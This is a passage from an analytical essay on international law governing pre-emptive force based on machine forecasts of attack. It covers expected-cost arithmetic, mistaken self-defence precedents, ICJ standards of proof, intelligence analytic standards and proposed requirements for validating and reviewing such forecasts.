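The simple rule compares striking now with never striking, but a government can usually also wait a day, revise its forecast, and decide again. Downey, in *Algorithmic Predictions and Pre-emptive Violence*, observes that a pre-emptive strike is irreparable while the prediction behind it is only probable.

Suppose that one more day would settle the matter, perhaps because a satellite will pass over the rival's ammunition depots. Suppose also that the attack, if it is coming, is equally likely to fall on any of the next 30 days. The alarm means an 8.7 percent chance of attack, which is the 9 percent figure before rounding. Waiting then has two expected costs:

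- The attack may come today: 8.7 percent × 1/30 × 1,000,000 ≈ 2,900 lives.
- The attack may be coming later, in which case the government strikes tomorrow: 8.7 percent × 29/30 × 20,000 ≈ 1,700 lives.

Together they come to about 4,600 lives, compared with 20,000 for striking today. Waiting is better mainly because the government learns in ten cases out of eleven that it does not need a war.

| What the government does | Expected deaths |
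|---|---|
| Strikes today | 20,000 |
| Waits a day and learns for certain whether an attack is coming | about 4,600 |
| Waits a day for a check that is right nine times in ten, then decides | about 14,600 |
| Waits a day, learns nothing and then strikes | about 22,800 |

As the last row shows, delay helps only if the government learns something or uses the time to prevent the attack peacefully. The information does not have to be perfect, but if it is, and the attack could fall on any of five or more days, waiting a day is better than striking now. This is a good argument for a time requirement even if one cares only about saving lives, since a state that is not allowed to strike early has to use the time it has.

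Using machines can sometimes reduce the harm from waiting to be attacked. Leys proposes that swarms of autonomous weapons should have to wait until they are attacked before firing, unless waiting would endanger people. A swarm can keep working after losing some of its drones, so if a rival wrongly thought to be peaceful attacks, only a few machines are lost. The same reasoning does not help a government that fears an attack on its cities.

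Waiting has no value if the attack could come only today. It would then lead to about 87,000 expected deaths, compared with 20,000 from striking, so under the rule the government should still strike, even though the alarm is probably false. An attack expected within hours meets any reasonable time limit. A time requirement therefore cannot prevent a strike based on a weak forecast, and the law has to require certainty separately.

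If the figures are right, that requirement leads to more deaths in this example. It still seems worth having, because a government will rarely know the figures and will often have reasons to distort them. Even Lubell, who accepts that a government may act on less certainty when it fears a terrible weapon, illustrates the lower standard with a figure of 80 percent, far above 2 or 9 percent.

### When a reasonable forecast turns out to be wrong

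Suppose the government in the airfield case was as careful as anyone could ask. Its 90 percent forecast came from a well-tested system, and it bombed the airfields after diplomacy failed. Documents found later show that the rival was bluffing.

RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) sets out three possible rules for a state that uses force by mistake: an honest mistake excuses the state, only an honest and reasonable mistake does, or no mistake does. The article favours the third.

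The strike is lawful if the mistake would justify it. If the mistake would only excuse it, the strike is still unlawful, but the actor escapes some or all of the blame. In a working paper on the use of force, Vidmar classes self-defence and Security Council authorisation as justifications. Vidmar argues that excuses are harder to fit into international law because no court has compulsory jurisdiction to consider them case by case.

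Domestic criminal law is more generous to people who make mistakes. In the United States, a person who kills because of a genuine and reasonable belief that an attack is imminent is usually justified, not just excused. Scholars dispute this classification. *The Role of Reasonableness in Self-Defence* defends it, arguing that the reasonable appearance of an attack gives a person the right to respond. Steinhoff (2020), in *The indispensable mental element of justification*, adds the practical objection that a test based on the facts alone cannot guide people, because they have to act on what they can know.

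Steinhoff is writing about the ethics of war, but the objection applies to governments too, since no government can know for certain that an attack would have come. Still, a person facing a gunman has seconds to decide and may go to prison, while a state with a 30-day forecast has time to check it and faces, at worst, a duty to repair the damage. A strict rule can still guide a state, because its officials know in advance that the state will be responsible for a mistaken strike.

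International law gives little support to a state that uses force because it mistakenly believes it faces an attack. Leys concludes that a claim of mistaken but reasonable self-defence is normally "no claim of self-defense at all", because force cannot be necessary to respond to an attack that never occurred. The main text on state responsibility, completed by the UN's International Law Commission in 2001, lists six circumstances that can make an otherwise wrongful act lawful. They include consent, self-defence and necessity, but not mistake. Lawyers have yet to work out the problem fully, though Hernández Páez (2024) devotes a book to it, *Mistake of Fact in Public International Law*.

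The best-known incidents point the same way, though none is a close match:

- In 1904 Russian warships fired on British fishing boats at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, taking them for Japanese torpedo boats. An international commission found that the firing was not justifiable, and Russia paid compensation.
- In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew thought it was a fighter diving towards them. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer system had correctly shown it climbing. The United States later paid the families without accepting liability.
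- In January 2020 Iran shot down Flight PS752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. It was expecting an American attack, having just fired missiles at American forces in Iraq after the killing of Soleimani. It first denied responsibility and then blamed human error.

In all three cases the people who fired thought an attack was already under way, and they hit somebody who was not part of any conflict. A state that bombs a hostile rival because of a forecast has a somewhat better excuse. But payment after each of the first two incidents suggests that governments expect somebody to compensate for the loss, whatever they call the payment.

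A forecast of an attack that never comes also differs from an ordinary mistake of fact, because the forecast may have described the risk correctly. If a system is well calibrated, no attack will follow one in ten of its 90 percent forecasts. The strike on the bluffing rival was lawful if the law requires only that an attack be very likely on the available evidence, but unlawful, however careful the government was, if the law requires that an attack was really coming. Much of the dispute about AI and imminence depends on which of these tests applies. Lawyers would face that choice with any kind of intelligence, but a percentage makes it hard to avoid.

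The strongest reason to choose the second answer, which treats the strike as unlawful, is that it lets the rival defend itself. States have no right of self-defence against lawful self-defence. If a reasonable forecast made the strike lawful, a country that had planned no attack would have to accept the strike or become the aggressor by shooting back. The second answer also removes an incentive for governments to buy a respected forecasting system to gain a legal defence for using force.

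But an unlawful strike need not have the same consequences as deliberate aggression. Regojo Montero (2022), a student thesis on mistaken attacks on civilian aircraft, argues that a reasonable mistake should reduce the reparations a state owes. Leys discusses the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts", under which a state would pay for the harm its autonomous weapons cause without accepting moral blame. Leys thinks this could help end a crisis, since leaders find it easier to admit a technical fault than a crime. In 2019 President Trump suggested that Iran had shot down an American drone by mistake, which made it easier for him not to retaliate.

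The same arrangement could cover a strike based on a false machine forecast, but governments might then blame the software for strikes they had wanted anyway. Full compensation would discourage this more than the reduced payments Regojo Montero suggests, and would leave the cost of a false alarm with the state that chose to act on it.

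## What should a machine forecast have to prove before force is used?

A government that bombs its neighbour because of a mistaken forecast will probably have broken the law, however careful it was. That determines who owes compensation afterwards, but officials also need to know what to require of a forecast before they act on it. No treaty or court has set a standard of proof for predictions of an attack. Two useful starting points are court rulings on whether a state proved that it was attacked, and American intelligence agencies' rules for how analysts express doubt.

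### Who has to prove it

In October 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. Three days later the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms. Iran sued, and the United States pleaded self-defence. In its *Oil Platforms* judgment, the International Court of Justice (2003) put the burden on the United States to prove that Iran had attacked it. The judges did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq was more likely to have fired the missile, because the American claim failed if the evidence against Iran was insufficient.

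The United States had a fair amount of evidence, but the judges found a problem with each part of it:

- Satellite and aerial pictures supposedly showed Iranian missile sites on the Fao peninsula. Even with help from both sides' experts, the judges did not find them clear enough.
- A Kuwaiti officer said he had seen a missile pass overhead. He gave his statement ten years later and had seen neither the launch nor the impact. The Arabic version of the statement left out the missile's direction.
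- Iran's president had threatened about three months earlier to attack the United States if it did not leave the region. The Court held that this could not show that Iran was behind any later attack.
- Shipping and defence publications blamed Iran, but the Court did not know where they had got their information. It repeated a warning from the Nicaragua case that many reports of a fact may come from one source, and are then worth no more than that source.

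In April 1988 a mine damaged an American warship, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, and the United States attacked more platforms. It told the Security Council that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had recently made the mines found in the area. Moored mines nearby carried serial numbers that pointed to Iran. The Court called the evidence of Iranian responsibility "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

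All this evidence concerned attacks that had already happened. The Court has never ruled on a forecast, but it would be odd if a state needed less proof for an attack that has not happened. In the airfield case, the government would have much clearer pictures than the United States had in 1987, but they would show aircraft, while the dispute would be about the rival's plans. The rival would not have to prove that it had no plan to attack, which hardly any state could do.

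### How much proof is enough

The Court has not said how strong the evidence must be, and several of its own judges complained about this in 2003. Green, in *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, distinguishes four standards that international courts have used:

| Standard | What the evidence has to do |
|---|---|
| Prima facie | Point towards the claim |
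| Preponderance | Make the claim more likely than not |
| Clear and convincing | Make the claim substantially more likely than not |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Leave no reasonable doubt |

Green thinks the Court implicitly required clear and convincing evidence in the Nicaragua and *Oil Platforms* cases, but was inconsistent in the Congo's case against Uganda. In that case, the Court rejected evidence of rebel attacks on Uganda because it was not "weighty and convincing", but seemed to ask only whether Uganda was more likely than not to have carried out an air operation at Kitona, in the Congo. Green wants a single, explicit standard, because states judge their own claims of self-defence first and a court may hear them years later, if at all.

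The American international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell has long argued that the standard should be clear and convincing evidence. In *Rules of Evidence for the Use of Force* (2006), she reasons that clearer rules leave states less discretion and so are more likely to restrain them. She has also collected cases in which the United States claimed to have "compelling" or "convincing" evidence, including its strikes on Libya in 1986, Iraq in 1993, and Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998. These cases suggest what standard a powerful government thinks it should meet, but they are weaker evidence that it met that standard. The American claim that a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory hit in 1998 was linked to chemical weapons has looked weak ever since.

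Under the restrictive reading of Article 51, a state needs the Security Council's approval to use force before an attack has begun, even if it has clear and convincing evidence that the attack is coming. *The Myth of Preemptive Self-Defense* (O'Connell, 2002) defends this reading, under which an excellent forecast gives a state reason to seek the Council's approval but not to act without it.

Britain, the United States and Australia have adopted Daniel Bethlehem's weaker-sounding formula, which requires a "reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that an attack is imminent. Just Security's *Self-Defense in International Law* (2019) argues that this could fall below even the preponderance standard, because a "basis" is enough for a prosecutor to open an investigation. That reading is probably too harsh, because Bethlehem specifies in a footnote that credible information must support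 the conclusion "with a high degree of confidence". But a government that quotes the formula without the footnote can hold itself to a much lower standard.

At first sight a 90 percent forecast meets any of these standards except the last. But doubts about the system also count. Suppose officials are 70 percent sure that the system works in crises like this one. If it doesn't, its output is worthless, and they are left with their earlier estimate of 10 percent. Their real estimate should then be:

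0.7 × 90 percent + 0.3 × 10 percent = 66 percent

That is more likely than not, but it is doubtful whether it is *substantially* more likely. The government can use the full 90 percent only if it proves that the system is reliable.

Article 51 does little to make governments supply such proof. It requires an immediate report to the Security Council but does not specify what the report must contain. In its letter of April 1988, the United States named the damaged ship and gave the time, the place and the number of sailors injured, but described its proof in a sentence or two. The Court said in the Nicaragua case that failing to report can suggest that a state did not believe it was acting in self-defence, but a state that sends a report without evidence faces no similar consequence.

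### Rules for analysts and for machines

After American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, Congress ordered them to adopt common standards for analysis. The director of national intelligence issued these standards in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203 and revised them in 2015. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. They must also say when a judgment has changed and why.

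The directive defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent, and "almost certain" as 95 to 99 percent. On this scale, a 90 percent forecast makes an attack very likely, which falls short of "almost certainly going to occur", the phrase in Michael Schmitt's last window of opportunity test. Schmitt was not using the agencies' scale, however.

Analysts must also distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the estimate, which depends on the evidence behind it, and may not put both in the same sentence. A program that prints only "90 percent" gives a likelihood but no confidence level. The directive applies to intelligence reports, however, and a president can lawfully ignore a report that meets every standard in it.

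In August 2025 the US federal judiciary published for comment a proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, on machine-generated evidence. The rule would apply when a party offers such evidence without an expert witness and a human expert giving the same evidence would have to meet the usual test of reliability. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the methods were reliably applied to the case. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The rule was not in force in late 2026, and on the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

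The draft note published with Rule 707 includes two questions that any defence minister could ask, although the rule would not govern decisions about war. The first is whether the training data represent the case at hand, and the second is whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. For a surprise attack by one state on another, usually no one has.

### Eight requirements

Based on these standards, a government should be able to show eight things before it relies on a forecast to use force. None is a legal requirement today. Some have support in published rules or scholarship, while others are inferred from how forecasts fail.

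| Requirement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A stated event and time window | Lubell's demand for a specific, identifiable attack; the fixed window is an inference |
| A disclosed base rate | An inference from the arithmetic of rare events |
| Calibration on unseen cases | Deeks and colleagues and draft Rule 707 on testing; calibration itself is an inference |
| Independent sources | The International Court of Justice on repeated reports; Directive 203 on describing sources |
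| Reasons an analyst can check | Deeks and colleagues, Roscini and Directive 203 |
| A search for deception | Directive 203, which lists deception among the things that affect a source's quality |
| A dissenting review | Directive 203 on alternatives, though a separate dissenting team is an inference |
| A record kept for later inquiry | Leys |

**The forecast must state an event and a time window**, such as "an armed attack on the northern province within seven days," so that people can check whether it was right. A forecast of "rising risk" can never turn out to be wrong, and "hostile action" could mean a single shot across the border. Because officials in the airfield case want to strike this week, they need one forecast for this week and another for the weeks after it.

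A minister should know the base rate, meaning what the system would have estimated before the latest evidence arrived. Choosing the comparison group is difficult because the rate will be far lower for all hostile states than for those that have massed troops at a border. An official who wants a war will prefer the higher figure, so the government should disclose more than one comparison and explain which it used.

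The forecasting system must be shown to be well calibrated on cases its developers did not use to build it, including crises that ended peacefully. Good scores on other kinds of questions are no substitute for this test.

**Independent sources.** Labels on reports would have helped with Iraq, but software creates new ways to count one source twice. For example, two language models that read the same news articles don't provide independent evidence. Analysts could test for this by deleting one source at a time and rerunning the forecast. If the forecast falls from 90 to 30 percent without one informant's reports, the case for war depends on that informant.

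A forecast must come with reasons that analysts can check. Deeks and colleagues think a system could, in principle, list the evidence behind its estimate, such as satellite images of troop movements, stockpiled weapons and the rival's behaviour in similar situations. Officials could then add what they know and notice what is missing. However, analysts usually cannot see how much weight a neural network gave each input. A language model can easily generate an explanation, but it may not describe what actually produced the estimate. Erskine and Miller warn that leaders may mistake fluent output for careful judgement and defer to it. Officials should therefore accept an explanation only if analysts can find the same facts in the original evidence.

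**Reviewers should search for deception.** Deeks and colleagues describe an attacker that routes a cyber attack through a third country and adds fake communications and forged videos, so that the victim's system identifies the wrong state as the attacker. Reviewers should ask who could have planted each piece of evidence and how hard that would have been. Radio traffic is much easier to fake than the movement of fuel and field hospitals for 100,000 soldiers. But suspicion of deception can also be abused, as when American analysts used it to explain why nobody could find Iraq's weapons. A search for deception is much less useful if it can only make the threat look worse.

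The forecast should go through a dissenting review, in which people with access to the same data write the best case that no attack is coming. Their paper should reach the leader unedited. This takes few resources, but it can become a formality. Israel created a devil's advocate unit in its military intelligence after the surprise attack of 1973, and its commanders still dismissed the warning signs before the Hamas attack of 2023.

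A government that uses a machine forecast to justify force should keep the inputs, the model version and the result of every run, including runs that gave an unwelcome answer, so that a later inquiry can examine them. Leys argues that states will have a reason to record more data if courts judge self-defence by the facts and put the burden of proof on the state that fired. The Israeli Harpy drone destroys itself when it hits a radar, so evidence that might justify the strike is lost unless someone has copied its data. Data from a forecasting system is easier to preserve.

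### Why a score cannot prove itself

Better engineering cannot remove the need for long observation to check whether a system meets the calibration requirement. If attacks come in 1 of 1,000 months, an alarm means a 90 percent chance of attack only if the system raises fewer than about one false alarm in 9,500 quiet months. That is nearly 800 years, so if a developer claimed to have built such a system, someone would have to watch it for centuries to be reasonably sure.

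The best possible result is no false alarms at all. But a system with a false-alarm rate of exactly 1 in 9,500 might also stay silent for a long time by luck. For 95 percent confidence that the true rate is lower, the test has to last until such luck would have no more than a 5 percent chance:

(1 − 1/9,500)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 28,500 months

For a single rival, the required total is about 2,400 years if the system raises no false alarms. With one false alarm, it grows to about 45,000 months, or 3,750 years.

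Developers could instead test the system on old data from many pairs of states. Fifty hostile pairs would supply 28,500 months in less than 48 years, but the test requires independent months, and these would be correlated. A quiet February between two rivals is usually followed by a quiet March for the same reasons, and during the Cold War one superpower crisis could put many armies on alert at once. Today's satellites and data feeds also did not exist for most of that period. Adding thousands of pairs like Bolivia and Mongolia, which have little reason to fight each other, would increase the number of months but not the number of relevant tests.

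Requiring alarms from two separate systems seems to make false alarms much rarer. If each system catches 95 percent of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm in only 1 of 10,000 quiet months. When both go off, the chance of attack rises to about 90 percent. A tester can confirm that each system's false-alarm rate is below 1 percent with about 300 quiet months, and can test both systems at the same time.

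The difficulty now is showing that the two systems are independent. Confirming from their record alone that they almost never go wrong together would again take about 28,500 months of observation. The alternative is to have a good reason to think they fail from different causes, as there was for the satellites and ground radar in Petrov's case. There is no such reason when two programs infer a rival's intentions from the same troop movements.

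The required false alarm rate is easier to meet in a crisis. If other evidence already puts the chance of attack at 10 percent, an alarm raises it to 90 percent if false alarms occur in fewer than about 1.2 percent of crisis months without an attack. Confirming that rate takes about 250 such months with no false alarm. Months within the same crisis are closely related, so a careful tester would want closer to 250 separate crises. The International Crisis Behavior project, an academic database, lists roughly 500 since 1918, but many happened before satellites existed, and some ended in war.

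A track record might one day justify some trust in forecasts made during a crisis, but it cannot do so for warnings of an attack with no preceding crisis. Both kinds of forecast need support from evidence that people can examine directly, such as an intercepted order or aircraft loaded with live bombs. If a government has evidence this strong, the forecast may add little to its legal case.

### What a weaker forecast can justify

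Most uses of a forecast do not need anything like this much proof, because less harm follows if it is wrong.

| Response | If no attack was coming | What the forecast needs |
|---|---|---|
| Look harder, for example by moving a satellite | The government wastes some time and money | Some record of doing better than chance |
| Disperse or shelter forces | It pays a modest cost and may worry the rival | A small but real chance of attack, in time to act |
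| Warn the rival or go to the Security Council | It may lose credibility or expose a source | A stated event, and reasons that other governments can follow |
| Use force | It has started a war | All eight requirements, and proof that the attack is imminent and nothing else would stop it |

Closer surveillance is nearly always the right first response to a forecast of attack, since it can show whether the alarm was false. Deeks points out that drones and satellites can now monitor a site for days or weeks, which may make waiting less dangerous. Dispersing aircraft can be worthwhile even when the chance of attack is only a few percent.

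A government can also go to the Security Council long before it could claim self-defence. Article 35 of the Charter lets any member bring the Council a situation that could lead to international friction, without proving that an attack is coming. Even if a permanent member vetoes action, an early meeting makes the rival answer questions in public and creates a record of what the government believed and when. The political scientist Michael Doyle, whose proposals Deeks summarises, would require a state to go to the Council before acting preemptively, though it would not need the Council's permission.

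This ordering fits the technology fairly well. Forecasts are most useful early, when there is time to check them and cheap precautions still work.

### Who would check

A government that reviews its own forecast will tend to approve it. In 2004 the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed outside review before and after preventive force. A state that wanted to strike would first present its evidence to the Security Council. If the Council refused, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies. After any strike, an impartial commission would investigate in the country attacked. The states that had used force would have to pay for the damage if the commission found their claims unjustified, and the states that had opposed the action would bear some of the cost if it found the claims justified.

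Buchanan and Keohane wanted to legitimize some preventive force, which most international lawyers reject, but the two reviews would work at least as well for claims of imminence. Governments tend to exaggerate less when they know someone will inspect the files and the ground afterwards. The coalition of democracies is the weak point, because friendly governments may be poor judges of one another's evidence, and states outside it would have little reason to accept its judgment.

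A commission could check whether the rival had issued orders, whether the sources were independent and whether officials had left out unfavourable model runs, though it could not establish whether the predicted attack would have come.

Other safeguards have to be in place before a crisis. Deeks and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance what error rates they will accept, involve international lawyers in the design work, and train officials to resist automation bias. They say states should also test their systems, assess their likely effects and keep supervising them as part of their duty of due diligence. They warn that other governments will not accept "the computer told us to" as a reason for war. They also worry that opaque systems could weaken parliaments that have a say in decisions to fight. A parliamentary committee with security clearance could review a system's test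 results every year, without waiting for a treaty.

International talks have paid less attention to this use of AI than to weapons. Leys found that the papers the United States, Russia and China had submitted to UN talks on autonomous weapons did not consider when a state may lawfully start using force. Erskine and Miller think that scholars and policymakers have concentrated on AI on the battlefield and neglected its part in decisions to go to war. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) reports that UN discussions in 2026 added a forum on military uses of AI. Governments could use it to agree on a modest first step, such as stating in an Article 51 report whether a machine forecast contributed to the decision to use force, what event it predicted and over what period.

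### Secrecy, speed and enforcement

Governments often publish a good deal of evidence when it suits them, though they will object that doing so would expose their sources, which is sometimes true. After Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, the CIA released a 12-minute video and gave a detailed briefing on why it thought the building was a reactor. Deeks thinks wider disclosure of this kind may do more to settle disputes about striking first than further legal argument.

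Disclosure lets other people find mistakes in the evidence, though it does not guarantee accuracy, as Colin Powell's 2003 speech on Iraq showed. Evidence too sensitive to publish could go to a small commission whose members have security clearance. A government should not expect evidence to count towards its burden of proof if it will not show that evidence to anyone outside, even if the government itself believes it.

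The objection that proof takes too long is weaker than it sounds. A government can do the slowest work, such as testing the system and calculating base rates, in peacetime. During a crisis it needs to check the sources, look for deception and hear from dissenters, and a 30-day warning leaves plenty of time for that. If missiles are already in the air, the state is responding to an attack and does not need a forecast. A government that has only hours may have to act on the evidence it has, but it should still have to prove its case afterwards.

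The complaint that nobody would enforce these requirements is harder to answer. Most disputes about force never reach the International Court of Justice, and its *Oil Platforms* judgment came 16 years after the first American strike. The Court rejected the plea of self-defence, but it also dismissed Iran's claim for compensation on a separate point about trade between the two countries, so the United States paid nothing.

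Standards can still matter without a judge to enforce them. Military lawyers can apply them when advising commanders before operations, and allies can apply them when deciding whether to lend their airbases. Leys suggests that doubts about the evidence for the Soleimani strike in January 2020 strengthened opposition to further escalation against Iran. Such effects are unreliable, and they are weakest against a powerful state that has already decided to use force.

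Most of the eight requirements apply to people as well as machines, and Directive 203 was written for human analysts. Nobody asks an analyst for 28,500 quiet months, but it is reasonable to ask for a program's test results because developers can run it on hundreds of past crises whose outcomes they have kept from it. An experienced analyst already remembers how those crises ended. Test results are especially important because a precise percentage can sound more certain than an analyst's opinion.

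But strict rules for software could perversely lead a government to switch off a good system and go to war on a hunch. To prevent this, the government should have to meet the same burden of proof for using force, whatever evidence it relies on. An official without a forecast would then have to show just as convincingly that an attack was coming.
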